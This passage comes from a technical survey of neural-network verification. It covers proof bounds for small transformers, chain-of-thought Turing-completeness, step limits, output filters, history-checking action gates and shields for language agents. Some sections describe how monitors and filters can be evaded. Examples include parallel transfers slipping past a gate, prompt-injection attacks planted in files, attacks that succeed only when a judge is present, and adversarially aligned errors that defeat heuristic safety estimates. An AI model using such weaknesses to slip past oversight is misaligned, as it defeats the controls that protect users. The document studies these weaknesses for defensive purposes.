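Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture, and the result of running that calculation on a particular model's weights. The limit is therefore valid even if the account of the mechanism is wrong, although it will then be low.

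They tried 102 versions of the calculation, including these:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Never examine three numbers together | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
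| Use the cheapest treatment of the attention scores | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The second proof, like the fast leak check for a single attention head, works because multiplying out the sum of the weights leaves one term per token. On the input 7, 50, 12, 30, the model is right if a sum of terms for these four numbers is positive for every wrong answer. If we ignore the small effects of position, that sum is the average of the sums for 7, 50, 7, 30 and 12, 50, 12, 30, so if the model is right on both of these simpler inputs, it is right on the original. The number of simpler cases and the work for each case both grow in proportion to the length of the input, so the total work grows only with the square of the length. With ten numbers instead of four, trying everything would mean running the model on about 10^18 inputs.

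The proof underestimates the models' accuracy because it counts an input as wrong unless all its simpler versions pass in their worst order. It leaves an average of nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unproved per model, although the models get almost all of them right.

Shorter proofs have to bound parts of the model separately and add up the worst cases, even if these cannot occur together. This loses precision, as it does in interval analysis, but knowledge of the mechanism helps to reduce the loss. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being attended to, so the proof can group all the numbers well below the maximum and consider only the worst of them. It also helps to split a quantity into its average and a small remainder before taking worst cases. Without this step, the proved accuracy drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

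The last two proofs in the table save almost no work on models this small, but the work they require grows more slowly as models get larger. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the bound on accuracy was tighter for models that matched the simple account of attention more closely. This bound can therefore be used to test how well people understand a model.

These guarantees concern the share of inputs on which the model is right, unlike the specifications in most of the verification literature. A proof of 95% accuracy may be valuable for a sorting task, but it allows the model to fail in any way on the other 5% of inputs. Such a proof is not much use for a model that must never reveal a password, particularly if attackers choose the inputs.

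### When the errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify a problem that may be worse in larger models. An account of the mechanism explains the main pattern in a matrix but leaves a small amount of noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way that noise could combine with the noise in the next matrix. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case no short proof can rely on the errors staying small.

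They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, an approach developed at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded their work. This approach treats unexplained quantities as independent until somebody finds a reason they are not, and then corrects the estimate. Suppose 10,000 small errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01, affect a model's output. In the worst case they add up to 100. If they are independent, their sum is typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A worst-case proof must allow for an error of 100, which may make the proof worthless, while a heuristic estimate allows for an error near 1 without examining every combination.

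Such an estimate could be available for networks far too large for a proof, and unlike testing on samples, it could take the mechanism into account. But it is not sound, because an attacker may be able to find an input on which the errors line up, and training may have produced weights that make them line up. In this example, the estimate would then be wrong by up to a factor of 100, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

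## Models that run in a loop: reasoning steps, agents and controllers

Most of the results so far concern a single pass through a network, which always finishes. Language models, agents and controllers run the network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input, so the system as a whole may never stop. A language model appends each token it chooses to the text and continues until it produces an end token, which it may never do. An agent adds an outer loop in which the model calls a tool, such as a file system, and uses the result to select its next action.

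### Reasoning steps as memory

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that softmax transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can carry out any computation a computer can.

Their proof uses C-RASP, the counting language described earlier. The model writes one token for each step of a program with counters, and finds the current value of each counter by counting the tokens already written. For example, no C-RASP program can decide in one pass whether a string has an even number of a's, but a chain of thought needs only two rules:

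- If the number of a's minus twice the number of S's is more than 0, write S.
- If it equals 0, write "accept".

On *aaaa*, the model writes S, S, "accept". On *aaa*, the difference goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where neither rule applies, so the run ends without accepting. If the first rule's condition were "is not 0" instead, the difference would continue to −3, −5 and so on, and the model would write S forever, even though every pass through the network finishes.

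If a model answers in a single pass, a verifier can find out what it does on one prompt by running it. But when models can write an unlimited chain of thought, no algorithm can decide, for every such model and prompt, whether the model will ever write a given token.

The theorem assumes that the text can grow without limit and that the arithmetic stays precise enough to compare counts at any length. The construction used in the proof can also be extremely inefficient. Counts do not record the order of symbols, so for general text the model first adds filler tokens until the text's length, written in binary, encodes where each letter occurred. This takes more than 2 million tokens for a prompt of 20 letters.

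Transformers can still learn some computations of this kind. Jiang and colleagues trained models to do tasks such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. When numbers were written as repeated letters, the models were at least 99.7% accurate on inputs of up to 300 symbols.

### When the context is full

A deployed model has fixed precision and a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that such a model is as powerful as a computer whose memory is proportional to the window, if the window is at least as long as the input. If the model uses only the tokens in this window and picks the next one by a fixed rule, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, like that of any finite machine.

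However, the software around the model determines what happens when the text outgrows the window. Cui, Wei and He (2026) compare several designs in *Position*. If the software replaces older text with a summary, the system's working memory stays constant however long the input is. If it keeps the text in a queue, shows the model the front of it and adds new tokens at the back, memory grows in proportion to the input. If the model can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of the model's weights, provided those programs have unlimited memory. A limited context window therefore restricts a chatbot much more than an agent that can write and run code.

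### Step limits

Melo and colleagues, who showed that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary models, propose two ways to obtain guarantees by design. The first is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps, and no later input can take it out of that state. For example, some developers make a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it produces a stop token, but a model in its final state would respond to every "Wait" with another stop token.

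Such a counter guarantees that the loop ends, and developers already limit the length of a model's output this way. If each step always finishes and there are finitely many possible inputs, verification becomes decidable. But every tool reply is also an input, so an agent that makes 50 calls and receives 1,000 bits from each can see 2^50,000 different sequences of replies. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that verification may remain intractable.

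The limit must also cover everything the agent starts, because a single tool call can schedule a program that keeps running after the agent has stopped. Stopping must be safe too. A drone controller, for example, cannot safely stop in mid-flight.

They also suggest subtracting a growing time penalty from the system's reward, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. They write that this mathematically guarantees halting, but the guarantee holds only if the system maximises the resulting score. A trained network may not, so a counter outside the network is more reliable.

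### Output filters

Their second construction is the filter mentioned earlier, which replaces any output that a judge program rejects with one that the judge accepts. Every final output therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the network's weights are, so nobody has to verify the network. The judge must always halt, and the developer must have an acceptable replacement for every input. The system also has to run the judge on every output, and users receive a stock answer whenever the judge rejects the model's answer.

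The guarantee covers only properties that a computable judge can decide from one input and one output. It excludes robustness and fairness, which compare two runs, and harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Suppose an agent may send each recipient at most $1,000 a day, but the judge checks only that no single transfer exceeds $1,000. Two $600 transfers to the same recipient on the same day would both pass, although together they exceed the daily limit.

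A judge that keeps a record of earlier transfers can block the second one. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that check each action against the history before it takes effect. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy, without interfering with agents that comply, exactly when every violation becomes certain at some definite step and the gate can detect that step. The daily limit meets both conditions. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because the gate cannot determine at the time of payment whether a confirmation will come, and it cannot reverse the payment later.

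*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) lists practical conditions for such a guarantee. Every action must pass through the gate, the gate must check the actions that have been completed, and a gate failure must block the action. If the agent requests both $600 transfers at once and the gate checks them in parallel, the gate may read a total of zero each time and allow both.

The policies themselves can be hard to analyse. Ray proves that if policies may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it ever forbids anything. If counters can only rise and rules compare them only with constants, an algorithm can decide this using polynomial space (PSPACE). This more limited policy language still covers spending limits and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws permission".

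Other policies depend on the meaning of text, so enforcing them requires a judge that can, for example, detect personal data in an email. Ray tested learned judges on an agent subjected to hijacking attempts. One judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, five attacks succeeded only when this judge was present, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

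Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable, and conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. This conclusion is too broad, because an outside filter can enforce simple rules about actions. Enforcing a spending limit, for example, takes one addition and one comparison. The result is more relevant to filters that must judge what a text means.

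### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

Verification of loops works best when a small network controls a physical system that follows known equations. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane. Once a second, a network with two neurons steers it by

u(x) = ReLU(−x/2) − ReLU(x/2) = −x/2,

and wind then pushes it by up to 0.1 metres in either direction. The next position is x/2 plus the push. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre and must stay within 1.5 metres.

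The reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time. Here it starts as the interval from −1 to 1. Each step halves the interval and then widens it by 0.1 at each end, which gives −0.6 to 0.6, then −0.4 to 0.4, then −0.3 to 0.3. This proves that the car stays in its lane for these three steps.

As with software, careless approximation causes false alarms. If the verifier bounds the position and the steering separately, it includes a case that cannot happen, in which the car is at x = 1 and steers a further 0.5 outwards. The calculated interval then grows to −1.6 to 1.6 after one step and −2.5 to 2.5 after two, although the real car is moving towards the centre. Practical tools therefore track how the steering depends on the position. They also have to cover the motion between control decisions, which follows differential equations.

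A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

1. B is at most 0 in every starting state.
2. B is positive in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where B is at most 0, one step always leads to another such state.

The system can then never reach an unsafe state. In the example, B(x) = |x| − 1 works, because a car within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.6 metres after the next step. The verifier only has to analyse one step, but somebody must first find a suitable B. If one candidate fails, the system may still be safe.

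### What verifiers can do with controllers

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four tools on 12 systems controlled by neural networks. The table gives a selection. The number of dimensions is how many numbers describe the system's state.

| System | Dimensions | Controller network | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | Four tools proved it in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
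| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 | Reach a target within 10 s | Three tools proved it in 7 to 11 s |
| Robot, ordinary training | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Two tools proved it in 135 and 412 s |
| Robot, training on sets of states | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | Same | Four tools proved it in 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | Reach and hold an altitude within 5 s | Two tools proved it in 33 s and 58 min; one could not |
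| Airplane | 12 | not listed | Keep position and angles within limits for 2 s | Three tools found a violation in 2 to 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance for 40 s | Unsolved |

The tool CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary robot controller and 2.3 seconds on the other. The two controllers have the same architecture, so the difference again shows how much training can help verification.

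The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of dimensions. The docking problem has only four, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on it to its non-linear speed limit. Frequent control decisions also make a system harder to verify, because each one can add to the approximation error. In a pole-balancing task with 500 decisions in ten seconds, CORA succeeded only after the range of each starting value was cut to 40% of its original width.

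Splitting the starting states into smaller boxes is a common way to improve precision, but it takes more computation as the number of dimensions grows. One tool needed 1,024 boxes for the drone. Splitting each of the 12 dimensions into ten parts would give a trillion boxes.

All the controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The proofs also depend on how the tool models the loop. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, which assumes that controllers act continuously, found a violation.

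### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A shield blocks dangerous actions, often during training as well as afterwards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a grid world where an agent must cross a slippery floor without touching lava. Its software builds a model of the grid and calculates the risk of each action in each state. The shield then hides from the agent any action that is too risky. As with an output filter, nobody has to verify the agent's network.

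If the agent must never touch lava, a shield can guarantee safety while blocking no more actions than necessary. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can preserve both of these strong guarantees when a small probability of failure is acceptable. Small risks add up over many actions, so whether another risky action is acceptable can depend on what the agent has already done.

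### What language agents lack

Controllers and grid worlds have a known model of the environment and a state that a few numbers can describe. A language agent's state includes its whole transcript, and its environment may include websites, other programs and people. Nobody has equations for how these behave, and the disputes over world models fully apply to language agents.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, obtain a guarantee by making the problem much smaller. Their agent works in a test file system with five tools and an option to halt, and they reduce its transcript to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether a destructive call has occurred. These facts also let their shield block harm that takes several steps, such as deleting files and then sending a message.

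The cautious shield estimates how each action changes these facts from 4,000 recorded runs, and assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data. The worst-case assumption matters because the recorded agent never did anything dangerous. A simpler shield that treated unseen outcomes as impossible certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent behind it caused harm every time. The cautious shield blocked actions when the data did not rule out harm, and its risk bound applies to any model placed behind it.

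They tested the shield with a scripted agent and six configurations of small language models, and hid malicious instructions in some of the files. None of the 1,050 runs with the shield ended in harm, compared with up to 84.7% of a configuration's runs without it. The largest model's success rate stayed at 55.3% with the shield, and one smaller model's rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because the shield made it go back and ask for confirmation.

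The guarantee requires the chosen facts to contain everything in the transcript that affects what an action does next. Baheri and Wei tested this on their data and correctly detected a problem when they removed the fact recording confirmation. They point out, however, that passing such a test does not prove the facts are sufficient. Engineers must also list every possible outcome of each tool call, although they need not know the probabilities. This is feasible for a tool that deletes a file, but not for one that runs any command the agent writes.

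## Does general capability require an unverifiable model class?

Every restriction described so far reduces what the models can do. Some researchers argue that this is unavoidable, for the following reason:

1. A generally capable system must be able to carry out any computation.
2. If a class contains such systems, no algorithm can decide the non-trivial behavioural properties of its members.
3. So a class that we can verify contains no generally capable system.

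A model class can be "able to carry out any computation" in two senses. It can contain a single universal program, which runs any program it receives as input, or it can contain a separate member for every computation. Rice's theorem requires the second kind of class, because undecidability cannot apply to a single program. We can build such a class by making copies of the universal program and loading a different program into each copy's memory in advance, much as developers give one language model many different standing instructions.

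Physical computers have finite memory, so none can carry out every computation. Two papers from 2026 try to extend the argument to finite machines.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no general procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and in polynomial time. The proof uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem for unlimited inputs, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem for finite machines.

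By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as towns and the roads between them. A first-order sentence makes a statement about the objects using phrases like "for every" and "there is", as in "every town has a road to another town".

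The proof again uses records of computations. For any program A, we can write a sentence that describes a complete record of A's run. The record is a grid with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell, where each row follows from the one before and the last row shows that A has halted. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when A halts. A verifier that tried structures of size 1, 2, 3 and so on would eventually find a record if A halts, but it could never confirm that no record exists.

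Gumbau Mezquita uses this to argue against Melo and colleagues' proposal to build AI only from machines that halt. Any particular finite machine can be checked, but the guarantee has to cover any finite configuration the system might change itself into next.

The theorem does not support this conclusion for real hardware, because it covers structures with no upper limit on size. A system confined to one computer is a finite machine even if it rewrites itself, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. The theorem also concerns a procedure that must work for any sentence, whereas a developer has one specification to check. Some statements can be proved for every size at once, as in the earlier proof that every balanced string of brackets has even length.

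Gumbau Mezquita also proves that checking a system in a fixed finite environment is PSPACE-hard in the worst case if specifications can use a logic with unrestricted recursion. Gumbau Mezquita infers that, if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential time, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

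A proof about today's model may not apply to the model that replaces it. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a rule that takes the text of any program and always returns the text of its next version. The main theorem makes these assumptions:

- Safety is a non-trivial behavioural property, and a program that never answers counts as unsafe.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
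- The program that never answers has an unsafe next version, and so does at least one safe program.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status, safe or unsafe, stays the same after one step. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. This property is behavioural because programs that compute the same function have equivalent successors, and it is non-trivial because the program that never answers has it and the safe program with an unsafe successor does not.

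The assumption about equivalent successors excludes most realistic self-modification, which changes code or weights. The network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and the one-neuron network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) give the same outputs for x from 0 to 2. If we add 0.1 to every bias, including the output bias, N(0) rises from 0 to 0.2, but the one-neuron network still returns 0 at x = 0. A training step can also affect two equivalent networks differently.

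Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the next step. The paper's own example contradicts this. There, "safe" means that a program halts on every input, and the rule produces a version that halts only on input 0. Every next version is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem is still true here, but only because a program keeps its status exactly when it was already unsafe, and no algorithm can decide whether it was.

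Whether we can predict that a program's next version will be safe depends on the rule that produces it. Under some rules we can't, even if we know the current version is safe. Suppose a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the next version is whatever program the current version prints on input 0. A program that prints the text of A on every input is safe because it always halts, but its successor is A, which may not halt on every input. No algorithm can decide whether it does for every program A.

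The paper also concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate only once it stops changing the function it computes. The infusion pump is a counterexample. If its final layer clips the output to between 0 and 5 millilitres an hour, and the rule may change any weight except those in that layer, the network can keep changing forever and every version will stay within the limit. The theorem doesn't apply because no safe version has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, but points out that it reduces the capacity for self-improvement. How much it does so depends on the property. The pump loses nothing from clipping if the right dose always lies within the range.

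Under a more flexible rule, the system installs a new version of itself only if the version comes with a safety proof that a fixed checker accepts. The system can't adopt safe versions that lack a proof, and it has to wait for each check. If it rewrites itself every hour and a check takes ten hours, it must either rewrite itself less often or run unverified versions. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, this delay is a separate problem from undecidability.

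Gumbau Mezquita objects that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it needs another supervisor, and so on without end. That may be true of a supervisor that judges outputs, but a proof checker can be much simpler than the system that finds the proof, as in Sun's proposal for eBPF. If the checker is correct and the AI cannot modify it, the checker needs no further supervisor, though people still need to trust the specification.

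The paper's conclusion acknowledges that whether any particular system becomes unsafe is an empirical question that no universal theorem can answer.

### The trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier for an expressive model class can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two are possible.

One of Agarwal's two theorems is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks, this is the NP-hardness result described earlier, so it assumes P ≠ NP. For transformers that can carry out any computation, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the hardness result applies to them.

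The other theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, supposedly even if P equals NP. It assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them, but only one is aligned. A polynomial-time verifier can query only finitely many inputs. If it gets the same outputs from both systems, it must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

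This proof covers only verifiers that run the system and look at its answers, whereas Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. The difference matters even in the paper's main example, a classifier that takes an input x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 when x is greater than a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester who tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 cannot distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. But a verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast.

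The problem would also disappear if P equalled NP. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is in NP for linear specifications, so a polynomial-time verifier that is both sound and complete would exist. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem that every "faithful" bounded verifier can be fooled has the same limitation, because it covers only verifiers that examine a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. Both results are correct about testing, but they do not apply to verifiers that analyse the weights.

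Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons. The specification requires an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of that region, but not for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it proved only that the output is at least 0.0002.

Agarwal presents this gap as confirmation of the theorem about finite evidence, but interval bounds do not rely on sampled inputs. They may have failed because they are too loose, or because the specification is false somewhere, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. An exact verifier could show which, because 32 neurons divide a plane into at most 529 regions, and each region can be checked with small linear programs.

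The theorem on sound and complete verifiers is the more convincing part of *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), and it does not rule out verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". The paper itself defines a safe system as one that either answers correctly or abstains.

### What an always-halting language cannot contain

Much of the dispute depends on what a class loses if all its programs halt. A total language cannot express its own interpreter. If it could, it could also express a program D with D(d) = D(d) + 1, where d is the text of D, and no program that halts can satisfy that equation. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, point out that essentially the same proof works for any class of always-halting functions that can express steps such as "add 1".

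*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents an apparent exception, an interpreter for the total language F-omega written in F-omega itself. Every F-omega program has a type, which specifies what it accepts and returns, and the interpreter receives programs in a form that preserves their types. Building D would require giving a program its own encoded text as input, and the type rules can forbid this.

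The exception depends on what counts as an interpreter. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, showed that under the same definition even a much weaker total language, System T, has a self-interpreter, and took this as a sign that the definition was too permissive. Ding and Zhang prove that the impossibility returns for F-omega if the interpreter receives programs as plain data and checks their types itself, as practical interpreters do. (They also assume an operation that combines the code of a program with its input.)

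A total language can still interpret itself under a step limit. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown (2024) built such an interpreter for System T. It gives the right result whenever the limit is high enough, but no System T program can calculate a sufficient limit for every program.

A restricted class of networks faces the same obstacle if it can express the steps that D needs. Then no model in the class can predict every other one on every input, which would matter if we wanted these models to check each other. But a model may still be able to predict smaller models, or run others for a limited time. The argument also gives no example of an ordinary task that the class cannot do.

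### Blum's size theorem

Manuel Blum's size theorem, from 1967, shows that a total language can express some functions only with very long programs. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains that, for any total language and any computable blow-up, some function's shortest program in the total language exceeds its shortest program in a general language by at least that much.

We can see why by constructing such a function, g. We choose a number N and list all programs in the total language with at most N characters. On input i, g runs the i-th program on i and adds 1 to the result. If the list has no i-th program, g returns 0.

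- g differs from every listed program on at least one input, so every program for g in the total language has more than N characters.
- Such a program exists, because g is non-zero for only finitely many inputs and a table can list them.
- In a general language, a program for g needs only an interpreter for the total language, the number N and a few extra lines.

If the interpreter takes 100,000 characters and N is 10^100, the general program is slightly longer than 100,000 characters, while any equivalent program in the total language is longer than 10^100 characters. We can make the gap as large as we like by choosing a larger N that still has a short formula.

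These functions can take extraordinarily long to compute. If a general program always finishes within 2^n steps on inputs of length n, a reasonably rich total language can express "simulate this program for 2^n steps", which lengthens the program by little more than the length of the simulator. The total-language version therefore has to be much longer only when the general program runs past any limit the total language can express briefly. Meyer and Ritchie studied one such language, in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed when the loop starts. The length of a program and the depth of its nested loops give a bound on its running time.

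Blum's theorem guarantees only that bad cases exist, but some natural tasks are awkward too. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* gives the example of the greatest common divisor, which a general program can find by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. System T can also compute this, but its basic loop only counts down by one, so the program becomes complicated and slow. Richer total languages allow more kinds of loop.

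Blum's theorem suggests that restricting the model class can make some networks far larger, but it does not give a useful estimate of how much larger. A network with L-bit inputs never needs more than a table of 2^L answers, so the increase is bounded. Results about particular classes, such as the doubly exponential gap between transformers and automata, are more informative.

### Bounded tasks need only bounded computation

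The first premise is false as stated, because a capable system need not be able to carry out every computation. Practical tasks have deadlines and limited memory, and language models that run on finite computers with fixed precision already write software and mathematical proofs.

However, a step limit does not make verification tractable. A capable class should at least contain, for any 3-SAT formula, a small network that checks assignments to it. Verifying such a class is co-NP-hard, as is verifying ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

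This version of the argument is valid, but it doesn't show that capable systems must come from such a class. A training method might produce useful models while excluding the ones that are hard to verify. To test this, researchers could train ordinary models and models from a class with a polynomial-time verifier on the same broad set of tasks, and check whether the performance gap closes as both get larger. The transformers with short local windows and one global head can't compare two distant tokens in the middle of a prompt, so we already know they will fall short on tasks that require this.

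### One capable model may have a proof

CSER replies to the undecidability argument by saying that developers need a proof about one program, not a procedure that works for all programs. This reply applies to capable models too. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes how a person could write a specification and a powerful AI could produce a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. The resulting class contains only models that come with proofs, and a simple checker can determine whether a model belongs to it.

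A program's termination proof can be kept separate from the program, as in NuPRL, a proof system described in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*. The program can then stay short and fast even if its proof is long. But Blum's theorem still applies, because programs paired with valid termination proofs themselves form a total language. So for some functions, every short program has either an enormous termination proof or none.

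Whether useful AI models have proofs of manageable length is an empirical question. The proofs by Gross and colleagues about small transformers are encouraging, but the way their error bounds build up may be a problem for larger models. A proof that some general language model never produces a forbidden output, for all prompts up to a realistic length, would show that at least one capable model has such a proof. If proof length grew much faster than model size across a series of increasingly capable models, that would be evidence against this approach.

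### A restricted network can call a general computer

A network that cannot run arbitrary programs can still write one and send it to a computer that can. The combined system regains most of the lost capability, while the network stays in a verifiable class. A step limit on each call, an approach suggested by Greg Brown's interpreter, keeps every call finite. The network can't always calculate how many steps a program will need, but it can choose a limit and try again with a higher one if the program runs out.

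The calls then need to be verified. Isolating the computer can rule out some harmful actions whatever program it runs, as with the interpreter that has no instruction for deleting files. It is much harder to guarantee that the program's answer is correct, or that the network will use it safely. Some answers, such as formal proofs, can be checked independently, but others, such as a forecast or a medical recommendation, cannot.

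This reply holds if most useful calls need only permissions that a gate can check. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once with unrestricted code execution and once with only the calls that pass such a gate. The test file system that Baheri and Wei used is too small to show how much capability the agent would lose in ordinary software work.

### Training may avoid the worst cases

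Hardness and undecidability proofs rely on specially designed models, such as networks that encode a logical formula or transformers that contain huge counters, and training may rarely produce models like these. The success of certified training supports this possibility for small networks, and the experiments on length generalisation suggest that transformers tend to learn tasks with short C-RASP programs.

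*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* cautions against assuming that hard-to-verify cases never arise. It cites the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The procedure can be programmed in a few lines, but when the post appeared nobody had proved that it reaches 1 from every starting number. Training might similarly find a short, useful algorithm whose behavioural properties are very hard to prove.

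For neural networks, the most direct evidence would be how verification time changes as trained models grow, with the same tasks and specifications at each size. Researchers would have to count the cases that time out, since omitting them would make the models look easier to verify than they are. They could also search trained transformers for mechanisms like the counters in the hardness proofs. Finding such counters in ordinary models would count against this reply more strongly than failing to find them would support it, because current methods explain only parts of a large model. An attacker who can influence the training data may be able to produce hard cases on purpose, so results from ordinary training would not cover models trained on unchecked data.
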